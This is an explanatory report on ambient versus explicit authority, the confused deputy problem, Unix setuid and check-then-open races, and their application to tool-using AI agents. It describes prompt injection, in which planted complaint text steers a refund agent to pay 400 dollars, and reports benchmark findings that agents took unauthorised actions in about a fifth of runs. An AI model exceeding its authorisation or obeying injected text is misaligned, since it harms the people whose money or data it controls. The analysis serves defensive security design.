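# Ambient and explicit authority in software, and how confusing them enables privilege escalation

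## Knowing how, being able and being authorised

In computer security, access control determines which programs may read, change or trigger what. When a program tries to open a file, query a database or move money, other software checks the request against a record of rights and allows or refuses it. Under *ambient authority*, the program only names the thing it wants, and the check consults all the rights the program holds. Under *explicit authority*, the request must present the particular right it relies on. The choice affects how easily a program can use its rights for a purpose that nobody entitled to decide has approved. It also affects *privilege escalation*, in which a person or program does something its own rights do not allow, either by gaining further rights or by directing how someone else's are used. Operating-system designers were working on these problems by the early 1970s,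 and the same problems have come up again with AI agents, which are language models that can call tools in a loop to carry out a task.

Suppose an online shop has a support program that answers complaints. The program contains the format of a refund request and holds a key, a secret string of characters that the payment service accepts for any refund on the shop's account. The shop has told the program to refund at most 50 dollars, and only on tickets assigned to it. Three yes-or-no properties describe any refund the program might attempt. Know-how means the program can compose a valid request. Machinery means the code, connections and credentials available to it would carry out the request. Authorisation means someone entitled to decide has granted this action for this purpose.

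| Action | Know-how | Machinery | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund 30 dollars on an assigned ticket | yes | yes | yes |
| The same refund after the key has expired | yes | no | yes |
| The same refund through a payment method whose request format the program lacks | no | yes | yes |
| Refund 400 dollars on an assigned ticket | yes | yes | no |
| Refund 30 dollars on a colleague's ticket | yes | yes | no |

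When the know-how or the ability to issue a refund is missing, the request fails at once, the customer gets no money and somebody looks into it. The dangerous combination is having both without authorisation, because the refund still goes through. 400 dollars leave the account, and the log records an ordinary successful refund.

The payment service cannot easily detect this because it receives only a payment, an amount and a valid key. The assignment of tickets is recorded in the shop's own ticket system, and the 50-dollar limit is in an instruction. At the payment company Stripe, for example, any person, agent or system with an account's secret key can do anything in the account, including issuing refunds, according to its *Restricted API keys* documentation. The owner can instead create a restricted key and choose Read, Write or None for each kind of resource, and Stripe's *API permissions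 reference* ties each permission to particular types of request. These settings can prevent a program from issuing refunds, but they cannot allow a 30-dollar refund while blocking a 400-dollar one.

Restricted keys that their owner has tagged as belonging to an autonomous agent are a partial exception. Stripe's *API keys* gives refund processing as an example of such an agent's work. Tagged keys carry the same permissions as other restricted keys, but Stripe automatically applies approval rules to them. An approval rule lets Stripe, which moves the money, enforce the part of the authorisation column that the rule covers.

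With agents, the gap often appears one step earlier, at the *tool call*, a structured request that the model writes and surrounding software executes. The request contains a tool's name and argument values, such as `issue_refund` with a payment and an amount. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, read the public code of Stripe's toolkit for agents and found that it limits which actions an agent can call, then forwards the amount and customer that the model supplied. Checking the format of an account number doesn't catch a well-formed number that belongs to the wrong person. The audit is by one independent author and covers only client code, so it doesn't show what checks Stripe's own servers may add.

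### Permitted and authorised

The 400-dollar refund was permitted but not authorised. Here, an action is *permitted* if the system's check would let the request through, and *authorised* if someone entitled to decide has granted it for this purpose. These are working definitions, and the literature does not share them. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the 1975 tutorial from which much of the field's vocabulary comes, opens with a glossary that defines "authorize" as granting a principal access to certain information. That definition does not separate the decision to grant access from its entry in the system's records. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of systems built from several agents, says of a manipulated agent: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." In the terms used here, that agent's action is permitted but unauthorised.

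Researchers distinguish authorisation from ability and know-how, though their terms vary. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, gives a model four possible decisions about a proposed action: act, refuse, request missing information, or ask for authorisation. The last applies when an action is feasible and fully specified but still needs the user's explicit permission. A model that asks for the customer's payment number has recognised that it lacks information, but getting the number doesn't give it permission to pay.

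It is hard to make the two senses coincide by writing every decision into the check. The 50-dollar limit is easy to encode, but purpose is harder, and decisions go stale. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent that its owner evaluated and approved on certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. A severe market disruption can overturn those assumptions while the model, strategy, tools and credentials stay the same. An order approved before the disruption may still be waiting in a queue, and a worker process that treats approval as permanent will submit it. Shajari proposes numbering each state of the agent's authority and rejecting orders that carry an old number. The evidence for this approach so far comes from scenario tests with a simulated broker.

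Miller and Shapiro drew an older distinction, easily confused with this one, in *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control. They use *permission* for what a program may do to things it can reach directly, and *authority* for every effect it can cause, including effects it obtains through other programs. Suppose Alice has permission to read a system's password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file in this sense, although his permissions have not changed. Similarly, the shop's customers hold no key to the payment service, but a customer whose complaints reliably trigger refunds has some authority over the shop's money.

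Neither of Miller and Shapiro's terms indicates whether anyone entitled to decide wanted the effect, as their card-game example shows. Solitaire needs only a window, the player's input and perhaps one file for a saved game. But on an ordinary operating system it can do anything its user may do, so it could read the user's mail and sell the interesting parts without breaking any of the system's rules.

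### Subjects, resources and the access matrix

A *subject* is the running program or process that makes a request. The *principal* is the person, organisation or account on whose behalf it acts; Saltzer and Schroeder call the principal the unit of accountability. Many systems check only the principal, so they give Solitaire the same access as a mail program run by the same user. A *resource* is whatever the request acts on, such as a file, a database row or a bank account. *Designation* means identifying that resource, for example by file name or account number.

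In *Protection*, Lampson (1971) arranged rights in a grid, with a row for each subject (which he called a "domain") and a column for each resource. Each cell lists what that subject may do to that resource. Part of this *access matrix* for the shop might look as follows:

| | Refunds | Tickets | Payout settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support program | create | read, write | none |
| Accounting program | read | none | read, write |
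| Customer's web form | none | create | none |

Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so systems don't store the whole matrix. A system can store each column with its resource, as an *access control list* of which principals may do what to it, or each row with its subject. Storing rows is one way to arrive at capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both designate a resource and carry the right to use it.

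The support program's right to create refunds fills one cell, and the word "create" cannot specify an amount or a ticket. In the most general version of Lampson's scheme, the owner of a resource attaches a procedure to it, with its own data, that decides who should get access. A procedure with access to the ticket system could enforce both of the shop's limits. Access control can therefore take the amount and the ticket into account, although common designs, including the payment check, do not.

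The matrix also leaves out designation. *Capability Myths Demolished*, another 2003 paper, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, argues that this omission hides one of the deepest problems in computer security. Access control lists keep the names that programs use for resources separate from the rights to them, so a program can name a file without indicating whose right should open it. The paper accordingly defines ambient authority as authority that its user exercises without selecting it. It compares this to a building whose doors have no keys and simply open for the right people. On Unix, a program that opens a file passes the file's name but no credential, and the call succeeds or fails.

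If the shop's software attaches the same refund key to everything the program sends, the right to issue refunds is ambient in practice, even though the key appears in every request and so seems explicit by this standard. The program doesn't select the key, which identifies the calling account but not the grant that permits a particular refund. A more explicit arrangement would issue a voucher with each assigned ticket, good for one refund of up to 50 dollars on that ticket, and the payment step would require it. The program would then have no voucher for a 400-dollar refund or for one on a colleague's ticket.

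The word "capability" has several meanings. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right of access, and the sense used here descends from theirs. Miller and colleagues identify several incompatible models that go by the name. They also discuss the "POSIX capabilities" of Unix-like systems, which are a fixed set of coarse switches, one of which allows its holder to change the owner of any file on the machine. Shajari uses "capability" to mean what an agent is technically able to do. Mellafe Zuvic's "capability gating" means choosing which tools an agent can call at all, for which *tool exposure* is a clearer name. This report uses *ability* for a model's skill.

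### Least privilege and complete mediation

Two of the design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 recur in almost every later proposal. *Least privilege* means that every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and shortens the list of programs to examine when something goes wrong. *Complete mediation* means that the system must check every access to every resource, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Designers should be suspicious of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, because the rights may have changed since.

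Both principles help the shop, but neither is enough by itself. Least privilege would replace the full-access secret key with a restricted one, so that a faulty support program could no longer trigger payouts, but even the most restricted key available may still allow refunds of any size. Complete mediation would put every refund through the check, but the 400-dollar refund would pass.

Miller and Shapiro also question whether least privilege should minimise permissions or authority in their wider sense. The shop's customers already have minimal permissions, with no access to refunds. Minimising their authority would also require the shop to limit what they can obtain through the support program, which it can't do by trimming the customers' own row of the matrix.

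Agents make both least privilege and complete mediation harder to apply. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can choose among several plans for the same goal, and each plan may need different resources. The smallest sufficient set of rights is therefore hard to fix in advance, and permission for one plan may not cover another. One agent action can also affect other tools, other agents and outside services, and complete mediation would have to cover all of these effects.

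### How a permitted action comes to be unauthorised

An attacker, or a mere mistake, can turn a program's own rights to the wrong end in what security researchers call a *confused deputy*. The deputy is a program that uses its own rights on a resource chosen by someone who lacks those rights, contrary to the purpose for which it received them. The name comes from Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, who told of a compiler that overwrote its owner's billing file at a user's request. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the condition in terms of the access matrix. Let R be the set of subject and resource pairs for which access is permitted. Confusion is possible when

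(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R,

and it happens when the agent carries out the user's request with its own rights. The paper's example is an employee who may not open the personnel database and asks an agent that may: "show me all employee salaries." In the shop's matrix the same pattern appears in the refunds column, where the customer's cell is empty and the support program's is not.

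Someone other than the user can steer the agent. In *prompt injection*, an outsider places text in what a model reads so that the model follows the outsider's instructions. For instance, a line in a complaint might tell the agent to raise the refund to 400 dollars. Such text can go in many places. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that planning steps, retrieved documents, the output of earlier tools and delegation to other agents may all come between a person's request and the resulting action.

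An attacker carries out a *takeover* without persuasion, by gaining control of a program, a machine or a credential and all the rights attached to it. *Delegation Without Trust* lists the theft and replay of an agent's credential as a separate threat from the confused deputy. The distinction matters in practice because cancelling a stolen key ends the thief's access, but giving a confused deputy a new key changes nothing, since the deputy will misuse it in the same way.

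In *overreach* there is no attacker. A subject uses its permissions beyond what anyone authorised, as when the support program refunds 400 dollars because the customer's story seemed to justify it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around the yes, yes, no combination. Its test environment deliberately leaves the unauthorised action technically possible, along with a legitimate way to finish each task. The benchmark covered 286 tasks and 24 combinations of model, settings and agent software, and agents took an action outside their authorisation in 19.2 percent of the 6,864 runs. Some tasks did contain malicious text, but agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 percent) than under malicious ones (17.6 percent). The tasks were developed from 44 documented cases in which agents had overstepped, so the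 figures describe behaviour in tempting situations, not a rate for everyday use.

Overreach is misuse of a right, and it becomes privilege escalation only when it yields further rights. The 400-dollar refund gives the support program no new rights. If the program had found an administrator's key in an old ticket and used it to change the payout settings, it would have escalated its privileges. *Delegation Without Trust* uses a broader definition, under which an injected agent escalates if it acquires *or exercises* permissions beyond what its task requires. This definition covers both the oversized refund and the use of the administrator's key. However, a program can issue the refund without gaining any new rights, so a system that guards only against the acquisition of new rights will not stop it.

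## How systems decide when authority is ambient

When a program makes a request without specifying which right it relies on, the system has to find the program's rights somewhere else. On Linux and other descendants of Unix, the *kernel* finds them in a record it keeps for every *process*, or running program. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls programs' access to the disk.

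### One call to open()

Suppose Alice starts a text editor on a shared Linux machine, and the editor runs `open("report.txt", O_RDONLY)`. The first argument names the file, and the second specifies read-only access. The Linux manual page *open(2)* lists no argument for a credential. Any process on the machine could pass the same name, so the name alone gives the editor no right to the file.

The kernel first works out which file the name refers to, by the procedure in the Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)*. If the name begins with a slash, the search starts at the process's root directory. Otherwise, as here, it starts at the current working directory, which the editor inherited from the program that started it. For a longer name, such as `/shop/accounts/report.txt`, the kernel goes through the directories in turn and refuses the call if it reaches one that the process lacks permission to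 search. Some entries are *symbolic links*, which redirect the search to another path, and the kernel follows up to 40 of them for one name. In the mailing-list discussion *String processing errors*, Shapiro (2026) points out that ambient authority is involved at every step of this search. One call can therefore draw on several of the process's rights before the kernel reaches the file.

The kernel then checks the file's permissions. Suppose `report.txt` belongs to Carol, the head accountant, and to a group called `accounts`, with the permission bits `rw-r-----`. These bits are a very short access control list. The owner may read and write, members of the group may read, and everyone else gets no access. The kernel compares the file's owner with the process's *effective user ID*, which identifies the user whose rights the process is currently using. If they match, the kernel applies the first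 three bits. If they don't, it checks whether the file's group is among the process's groups and, if so, applies the middle three. Otherwise, it applies the last three. Alice is not the owner, but she is in `accounts`, so the call succeeds.

The kernel checks only one set of permission bits for each request. If Carol turned off her own read bit, the kernel would deny her access even though the rest of her department could still read the file. On a traditional Unix system, the superuser (user ID 0) bypasses the bits.

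The editor did not choose any of these numbers. According to the Linux manual's *credentials(7)*, a new process inherits copies of its parent's user and group IDs, so by default whatever Alice starts from her login session runs as Alice. (Strictly, Linux compares a separate filesystem user ID, but this normally equals the effective one.) The editor also cannot tell `open()` which of Alice's rights to use, for example by asking it to open a file only if `accounts` may read it. Suppose Alice also belongs to a `payroll` group. If a bug in the editor substitutes the name of a payroll file for `report.txt`, her payroll membership lets the editor open that file too.

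When the check succeeds, the kernel returns a *file descriptor*, a small number such as 3 that refers to an entry in the kernel's table of open files. The editor then reads from descriptor 3 instead of using the file's name. The descriptor identifies the file and lets the editor read it but not write to it, because the editor asked only to read. If somebody deletes `report.txt` or replaces it with another file, the descriptor still refers to the original, according to the manual page that Arch Linux distributes. The editor can't reach other files by guessing numbers, because each process's descriptors refer only to files it already has open.

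An ordinary Unix program uses ambient authority to open a file and explicit authority, in the form of a file descriptor, for every read and write afterwards. Miller and colleagues rate descriptors as nearly equivalent to capabilities. The main difference is how processes pass descriptors to one another.

### Programs that run with their owner's rights

Alice must be able to change her own password, but only the superuser may write to the file that stores passwords. Unix deals with this through the *setuid bit*, a mark on a program file that makes the program run with the rights of the file's owner. Dennis Ritchie came up with the idea, and Bell Laboratories applied for a patent on it in 1973.

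A setuid process has to keep track of two users, and Chen, Wagner and Dean, in *Setuid Demystified*, describe the three numbers that modern systems use to do it. The *real user ID* identifies the person who started the program. The effective user ID decides most access checks. The saved user ID stores an earlier value so that the process can return to it. For a password program that belongs to the superuser, root, they change as follows:

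| Moment | Real | Effective | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's shell, before the program starts | Alice | Alice | Alice |
| The password program starts | Alice | root | root |
| It drops root's rights temporarily | Alice | Alice | root |
| It drops them permanently | Alice | Alice | Alice |

A program can select which rights to use by changing its effective ID, but this is a crude method. The choice applies to every later call until the program changes it again, and an individual `open()` call doesn't show which ID the programmer meant it to use.

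Giving up privileges is also easy to get wrong, because the `setuid()` call behaves differently across systems. Chen and colleagues examined systems from around 2002 and found that on Linux and Solaris, the call changed all three user IDs (real, effective and saved) if the effective user was root, but otherwise only the effective one. On FreeBSD it changed all three in either case. A setuid program owned by an ordinary account could therefore give up its owner's rights permanently on FreeBSD, while the same code on Linux would leave those rights in the saved ID, where anyone who took over the process could restore them. They also found a bug in the Linux kernel of the time that let a certain sequence of calls leave the filesystem ID at root after the other three had changed to an ordinary user.

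### Checking first and opening afterwards

Consider a setuid program that belongs to root and prints any file the user names. If it simply calls `open()`, the kernel checks root's rights and every user can print every file. In 1979 Unix gained a call that seemed to be the answer. `access()` takes a name and checks it against the *real* user's rights, so a program can ask whether the person who started it could have read the file. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, reconstruct the intended use, which amounts to this:

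```
if (access(path, R_OK) == 0)
    fd = open(path, O_RDONLY);
```

These are two separate calls, and each looks up the name independently. Suppose Bob passes the name `draft.txt`, a symbolic link he controls.

| Event | Where `draft.txt` leads | Whose rights the kernel checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program calls `access()` | Bob's own notes | Bob's | allowed |
| Bob redirects the link | the payroll file | | |
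| Program calls `open()` | the payroll file | root's | allowed |

The program prints the payroll file for Bob. Both of the kernel's permission checks were correct, but they concerned different files and different users. Security researchers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race. A 1993 advisory described this flaw in xterm, a widely used terminal program, and the Linux manual page for *access(2)* now includes a warning against using the call for this purpose.

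Adding more checks doesn't help against an attacker with good timing. Dean and Hu prove this for programs that can check the user's rights to a file only by its name and cannot check and open the file in one step. Whatever sequence of calls the program makes, the attacker can put a harmless file under that name just before each check and put the forbidden file back just after it. Every check then passes, and every other call acts on the same forbidden file, so the program finds no inconsistency.

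The proof assumes that the attacker wins every race. Dean and Hu tried to make that assumption false by repeating the pair of calls *k* more times and confirming each time that `open()` had returned the same file. The attacker must then win at least 2*k* + 1 races. If each is an independent event with probability *p*, the attack succeeds with a probability of about

*p*^(2*k* + 1).

Their measurements of *p* looked encouraging. On a 500 MHz FreeBSD machine, their attack program succeeded against the unrepeated pair of calls 14 times in a million tries. On similar hardware running Linux, it succeeded once in 500,000 tries and then not at all in another million. On a much older Sun workstation, it succeeded 1,316 times in a million, probably because a slower processor executes fewer instructions before the system switches to another process. At the FreeBSD rate, one extra round would cut the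 odds of success to about 3 in a million billion.

A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005) replied with a paper under the same main title, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, describing an attack that beat the defence with very high probability. They also broke a stronger, randomised version. The low success rates came from one attack program, so they were weak evidence of what a better one could do.

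The race can happen only if the name can come to mean a different file and `open()` uses the program's own rights. Dean and Hu suggest a new flag, `O_RUID`, that would tell `open()` to check the real user's rights instead. Bob could still redirect his link, but he would reach only files he could already read. They also consider a call that would check the user's rights to an already open file through its descriptor, which cannot be redirected. Both proposals require a kernel change. Without one, programs can follow the Linux manual's advice and switch the effective ID to the real user's before calling `open()`. This works but brings back the portability problems that Chen and colleagues found.

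Ambient authority is not the only cause of these problems. Shapiro argues that an attacker can cause almost all of the same problems by changing what a name refers to. Even with `O_RUID`, Bob could redirect `draft.txt` after the program had recorded which file it was about to print, and the record would be wrong. Linux's newer `openat2()` call can refuse to follow any symbolic links, which limits what a name can refer to but doesn't change how the system chooses which rights to apply.

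### Keys, tickets, roles and addresses

User IDs are only the oldest source of ambient authority. Programs that talk to other machines pick up rights from several more.

| Source | What goes out with the request | What attaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable that holds a key | the key, or a signature made with it | the service's client library |
| Cached login ticket | proof that the user has logged in | the login software |
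| Cloud machine role | a signature made with the role's temporary key | the cloud provider's client library |
| Network position | the sender's network address | the network connection |

An *environment variable* is a named piece of text that a process normally passes to every program it starts. If the shop puts its payment key in one, a helper script three programs down the chain can issue refunds, although nobody decided it should. Login tickets in a single sign-on system such as Kerberos work similarly. Alice types her password once, and her machine stores a ticket. When one of her programs later names a file server, the login software uses the stored ticket to get another for that server and presents it on her behalf.

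A cloud provider can assign a role to a whole rented machine, and by default any program on it may be able to fetch that role's temporary keys. Access based on network position can be even less selective, since an internal service that accepts every request from the office network treats the accounting system and a visitor's infected laptop alike. Browsers also create ambient authority when they attach cookies to requests automatically.

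Keys, tickets and roles do put a credential in the request, but the program doesn't select it, as with the shop's refund key. As a rough test, authority is ambient in practice if the program only has to change the name it supplies to reach a different resource. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview*, a draft from a standards body, likewise counts authority assigned by identity or role as ambient.

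### The case for checking identity

Designers have known about these weaknesses for decades, but most systems still decide access by identity because people are easier to keep track of than processes. The shop may have thirty employees whose machines start thousands of processes a day. An administrator can know all thirty and form a view about each. Miller and colleagues criticize access control lists but accept that this is the lists' appeal. In 2003, however, they knew of no system using these lists that gave each process its own rights, because the lists would have to keep up with processes that constantly start and end. Creating a separate account for a program helps, but every running copy of that program still has the same rights.

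Storing the rights with the file also helps auditors and managers see who can reach it. The owner, group and nine permission bits of `report.txt` fit on one line. Access also depends on the directories above the file, the superuser, and any setuid program that will read the file for someone else, but that line is a much better starting point than searching every process for a reference to the file.

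Revocation is simple for the same reason. When Alice leaves, the shop disables one account and she can no longer log in to reach her files. Nobody has to track down the keys she once held. But a process that is already running keeps its copies of her group IDs, and a descriptor that is already open keeps working even after Carol changes the permission bits, because the kernel checked them when the file was opened. Saltzer and Schroeder told designers to be suspicious of reusing an earlier check in this way. To cut off Alice's access immediately, an administrator also has to end her running processes.

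Existing software also makes ambient authority hard to replace. Programs exchange file names as plain text in scripts, settings files and command lines, and an administrator can change who may open a file without modifying any of them. If every request had to carry its own right, someone would have to rewrite those programs or put an adapter in front of them. Dean and Hu knew that a small kernel change would permanently close the race condition they studied, but they still looked for a repair that would run on existing systems.

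## How a privileged program is led to misuse its authority

Bob needed good timing to make the printing program open the payroll file for him. In the incident that gave the confused deputy its name, a user only had to know what a file was called. The incident took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy published his account in 1988, about eleven years later, and calls it nearly true, with inessential details changed.

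### The compiler in SYSX

Tymshare's operating system protected files much as Unix did. The directory SYSX contained a compiler, which users started by typing `RUN (SYSX)FORT`. They could also name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler was supposed to write that file with the user's rights, which it received when the user ran it.

The staff also had the compiler collect statistics on which features of the programming language people used. It wrote these to a file called `(SYSX)STAT`, a name fixed in its code. To allow this, they gave the compiler a *home files license*. The operating system let any program with this license write to files in the program's own directory.

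SYSX also contained `(SYSX)BILL`, the billing records. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the name of the debugging file. The compiler asked the operating system to open `(SYSX)BILL` for output. The system allowed the request because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had followed its instructions exactly. Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, remarks in a mailing-list discussion (Karp, *Confused deputy*, 2026) that despite its name, the attack has nothing to do with confusing the deputy.

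### Hardy's attempted repairs

Hardy considers three ways the compiler could check the file name before writing, and rejects them all. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the debugging code, and some users might be entitled to write there. It could refuse only `(SYSX)BILL`, but SYSX contained other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

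People still suggest checks of this kind. In an earlier mailing-list discussion, *Is this a confused deputy?*, Karp (2025) reports that several people found Hardy's example unconvincing and that people commonly objected that the compiler should check which file the caller specifies. He replies that files in a conventional system don't differ in type, so the compiler has little basis for such a check. Mike Stay adds in the same discussion that a programmer can check names against each rule that matters, but will eventually forget one. Even a correct check of a name can be out of date by the time the program opens the file, as the race between `access()` and `open()` showed.

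According to Hardy, the debugging code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the compiler received its license. To notice the problem, whoever granted the license would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and even then it was not clear what to change.

A narrower license would have solved only part of the problem. If the license had covered only STAT, the billing records would have survived. But a user could still have named STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics, and Hardy reminds anyone attempting a solution without capabilities that STAT needs protection too. Many retellings leave this out. Miller and colleagues, for example, simplify the story so that the compiler writes the billing records itself, and they conclude that the compiler had only the access it should have had but used it for the wrong purpose.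 That is true of their version, but in Hardy's the compiler had no reason to write to BILL, so least privilege would have protected that file. Least privilege could not have protected STAT in the same way, because the compiler needs to write to it.

The staff also tried changing the operating system's rules for opening files. Each new clause that allowed a category of access made some secure program insecure, and each restriction broke some legitimate program. The last time Hardy wrote the rules down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

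Then they added a "switch hats" system call that let the compiler select one of its two sources of authority. It would choose the license before writing statistics and the user's rights before writing debugging output. A request to open `(SYSX)BILL` as the debugging file would then fail. This resembles how a setuid program changes its effective user ID, and it solved the compiler's problem. However, some other applications needed more than two authorities, and the system had kinds of authority that did not concern files. Hardy found no obvious way to generalise the call, and the changes it required were scattered through the system.

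Hardy therefore objects to switching hats because it is cumbersome and limited in scope. He gives no details of the applications that needed more authorities. When he wrote the article, he was also senior architect at Key Logic, whose KeyKOS operating system was built on capabilities. His account is good evidence of how the fault arose, but weaker evidence that no conventional repair could have worked.

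As an exercise, he asks the reader to show that another repair, access control lists, does not solve the problem. If STAT had a list of the programs and people allowed to write to it, the list would have to include the compiler so that it could record statistics. When the compiler then asked to write to STAT, the system would check the same program, file and operation whether the file name came from the compiler's code or from a user. Close (2009) argues more generally in *ACLs Don't* that access control lists cannot decide correctly when more than two principals are involved, because the system does not retain the necessary information as messages pass between them. At Tymshare, the missing information was that the user had chosen the file name.

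### Separate sources for the name and the right

According to Hardy, the fundamental problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources and could not keep them apart. It was meant to use the license for statistics and the user's rights for debugging output, but it could not specify which to use when it asked to open a file. The system allowed the request if either source was sufficient.

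Hardy also saw it as a sign of poor design that one mechanism told the compiler which file to write and another authorised it to write there. For the statistics, the file name came from the compiler's code and the right to write came from its license, and the staff had arranged both for the same purpose. For ordinary debugging output, both came from the user. In the attack, the name came from the user and the right from the license. Nobody had intended that combination, but the operating system could not distinguish it from the other two. His preferred remedy was a capability, which would have made the user supply the right to write the debugging file along with its identity.

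A program can also be misled by a name it receives in reply to its own request. In a case from Karp's 2025 discussion, Alice keeps a file of words for each letter of the alphabet and asks Bob's service which files to update for a given word. Bob names some other file of hers, and Alice overwrites it using her own rights. Karp considers this the same vulnerability, because one party names a file that another writes. Among the participants who disagreed, Gernot Heiser called Bob a malicious trustee, and another objected that Alice could not be a deputy when she was acting for herself. Whatever the case is called, the cause is the same as at Tymshare. An AI agent that acts on text returned by one of its tools is in Alice's position.

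### Defining the attack by rights and requests

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, a single-author preprint from July 2026, gives a formal definition. A privilege is a pair (o, r), meaning operation o on resource r, and Priv(p) is the set of privileges that principal p holds. A confused deputy occurs when, for some user U, deputy D and privilege (o, r):

1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U);
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D);
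3. U sends D a request;
4. D performs (o, r) as a consequence of that request.

The loss of the billing records fits this description. The user lacked the privilege (write, BILL), but the compiler had it and exercised it because of the user's request.

The definition also fits (write, STAT) when the compiler works as intended. The user cannot write to STAT, the compiler can, the user asks it to compile a program, and it records statistics as a result. All four conditions hold for a write that the compiler's owners wanted. They also hold whenever Alice changes her own password with the setuid program. Privileged services exist largely to do things for people that they could not do directly, so this definition covers a great deal of legitimate work.

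Later in the paper, Gallo narrows the definition to require that the request designated the target and that the requester was not entitled to *cause* the action, either directly or through someone else. The table applies this version to Gallo's three examples and to the case where a user names STAT as the debugging file.

| Action | Did the request designate the target? | Was the requester entitled to cause it? | Result |
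|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler writes statistics to STAT | no | no | compiler's own housekeeping |
| Payment service moves money for a customer | yes | yes | legitimate delegation |
| Compiler writes debugging output to BILL | yes | no | confused deputy |
| Compiler writes debugging output to STAT | yes | no | confused deputy |

The compiler can write to STAT both legitimately and illegitimately in the same run, for the same user and under the same license. The two writes differ in who chose the file and whether the write serves the license's purpose. The staff granted the license so that the compiler could record statistics, not to let users choose where debugging output goes. A user's choice is legitimate when the program was given its authority to carry out such choices. A payment service, for example, has access to the banking system so that customers can tell it where to send their money.

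Gallo proves that a rule which considers only the privilege must treat both writes to STAT alike. This follows almost immediately from the definition, but it shows why rewriting the access matrix doesn't help. Both writes fall in the same cell, so a check needs some information about how each came about to tell them apart.

Gallo therefore proposes that every step in a computation carry a set of privileges C, linked to the step that caused it. The set can stay the same or shrink, so that

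C₀ ⊇ C₁ ⊇ … ⊇ Cₙ,

where C₀ contains what the original requester may cause. If (write, BILL) is not in C₀, it cannot appear in any later set, and Gallo concludes that a confused deputy is impossible in any valid execution.

But the compiler must still write its statistics, and (write, STAT) is not in the user's C₀ either. Gallo treats that write as the start of a new chain, with the compiler itself as the origin. The model does not determine when a program may start a new chain. Gallo acknowledges that an attacker could influence a program into treating an action caused by a request as its own, and leaves the problem to future work. So the impossibility result applies only if something outside the model correctly labels each action as the program's own or as caused by a request, and the compiler at Tymshare had no way to supply that label.

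### Defining the attack by its outcome

*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) takes a different approach, based on research into *information-flow integrity*, which concerns whether untrusted data can affect trusted data. Its definition compares the results of running a program with different attackers, and does not refer to requests or to who named what.

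They use a very small programming language in which every storage location has an owner and every command runs with a stated level of authority. Their main example is a compiler service. Adapted to Hardy's files, it looks like this:

```
caller:    any commands the attacker chooses
compiler:  write compile(source) to the file that output refers to
compiler:  write features(source) to STAT
```

The caller can set `source`, the program to compile, and `output`, a reference to a file. The caller cannot write directly to BILL or STAT.

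To test the program, one lists the locations an attacker might want to change and examines the final value of each. The program is free of confused deputy attacks if every location meets at least one of these conditions:

- **No control.** The final value would be the same whatever commands the attacker had supplied.
- **Direct write.** The attacker could have put that final value there without the deputy's help.

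This analysis covers only the caller's commands and the compiler's first line. If the caller makes `output` refer to BILL, different source programs leave different contents in BILL, so the caller controls what BILL contains. The caller could not have written those contents directly, so the program is open to attack. If `output` refers to one of the caller's own files, the caller still controls the contents but could have written them directly, so there is no attack.

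The definition has the same problem as Gallo's once the compiler's second line is included. The caller chooses `source`, the statistics depend on `source`, and the caller cannot write to STAT, so the legitimate statistics count as an attack. The same happens in Rajani and colleagues' own version, where the compiler calculates a bill from the source program and writes it to the billing file.

They solve this by letting the programmer mark a section of code as *endorsed*, meaning that the deputy is deliberately acting on the attacker's input. The revised definition applies the test only to unbroken stretches of the program that contain no endorsed section. If the programmer endorses the statistics line, it is exempt, while the caller's commands and the compiler's first line still fail. This gives the right answer for the compiler, but an unwise endorsement also exempts a line. The endorsed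 statistics line would be exempt even if `features` simply copied the caller's text into STAT. Endorsement lets a programmer state what a right is for, but someone still has to make sure the code uses it only for that purpose.

Rajani and colleagues prove that *non-interference*, a standard form of information-flow integrity, rules out confused deputy attacks as they define them, but that a program can be free of these attacks without satisfying non-interference. Non-interference requires that nothing an attacker can write, including data already in memory when the program starts, affects the final contents of protected locations. Suppose a program copies into STAT a file that the caller could have edited, and the caller never gets to run any commands. The program violates non-interference because the result depends on untrusted data, but there is no confused deputy attack because no attacker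 takes part. The two conditions differ because non-interference compares runs from different starting memories, whereas their test keeps the starting memory fixed and varies only the attacker's commands.

### What capabilities can and cannot prevent

Rajani and colleagues give their small language two sets of rules. Under the access control rules, a program may hold a reference to any location, and the system checks the program's authority when it tries to write there. Under the capability rules, a program cannot hold a write reference that it isn't entitled to use. The system checks every value the program computes or reads, and stops the program if the value is such a reference.

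They prove that access control allows every step the capability rules allow, but not the reverse. Suppose a program that may write to a notebook file but not to BILL tries to store a reference to BILL in the notebook. Access control allows this because the program is writing only to the notebook, while the capability rules block it because the program would first have to hold a reference to BILL. The two systems are therefore not equivalent, which Miller and colleagues had argued informally in 2003.

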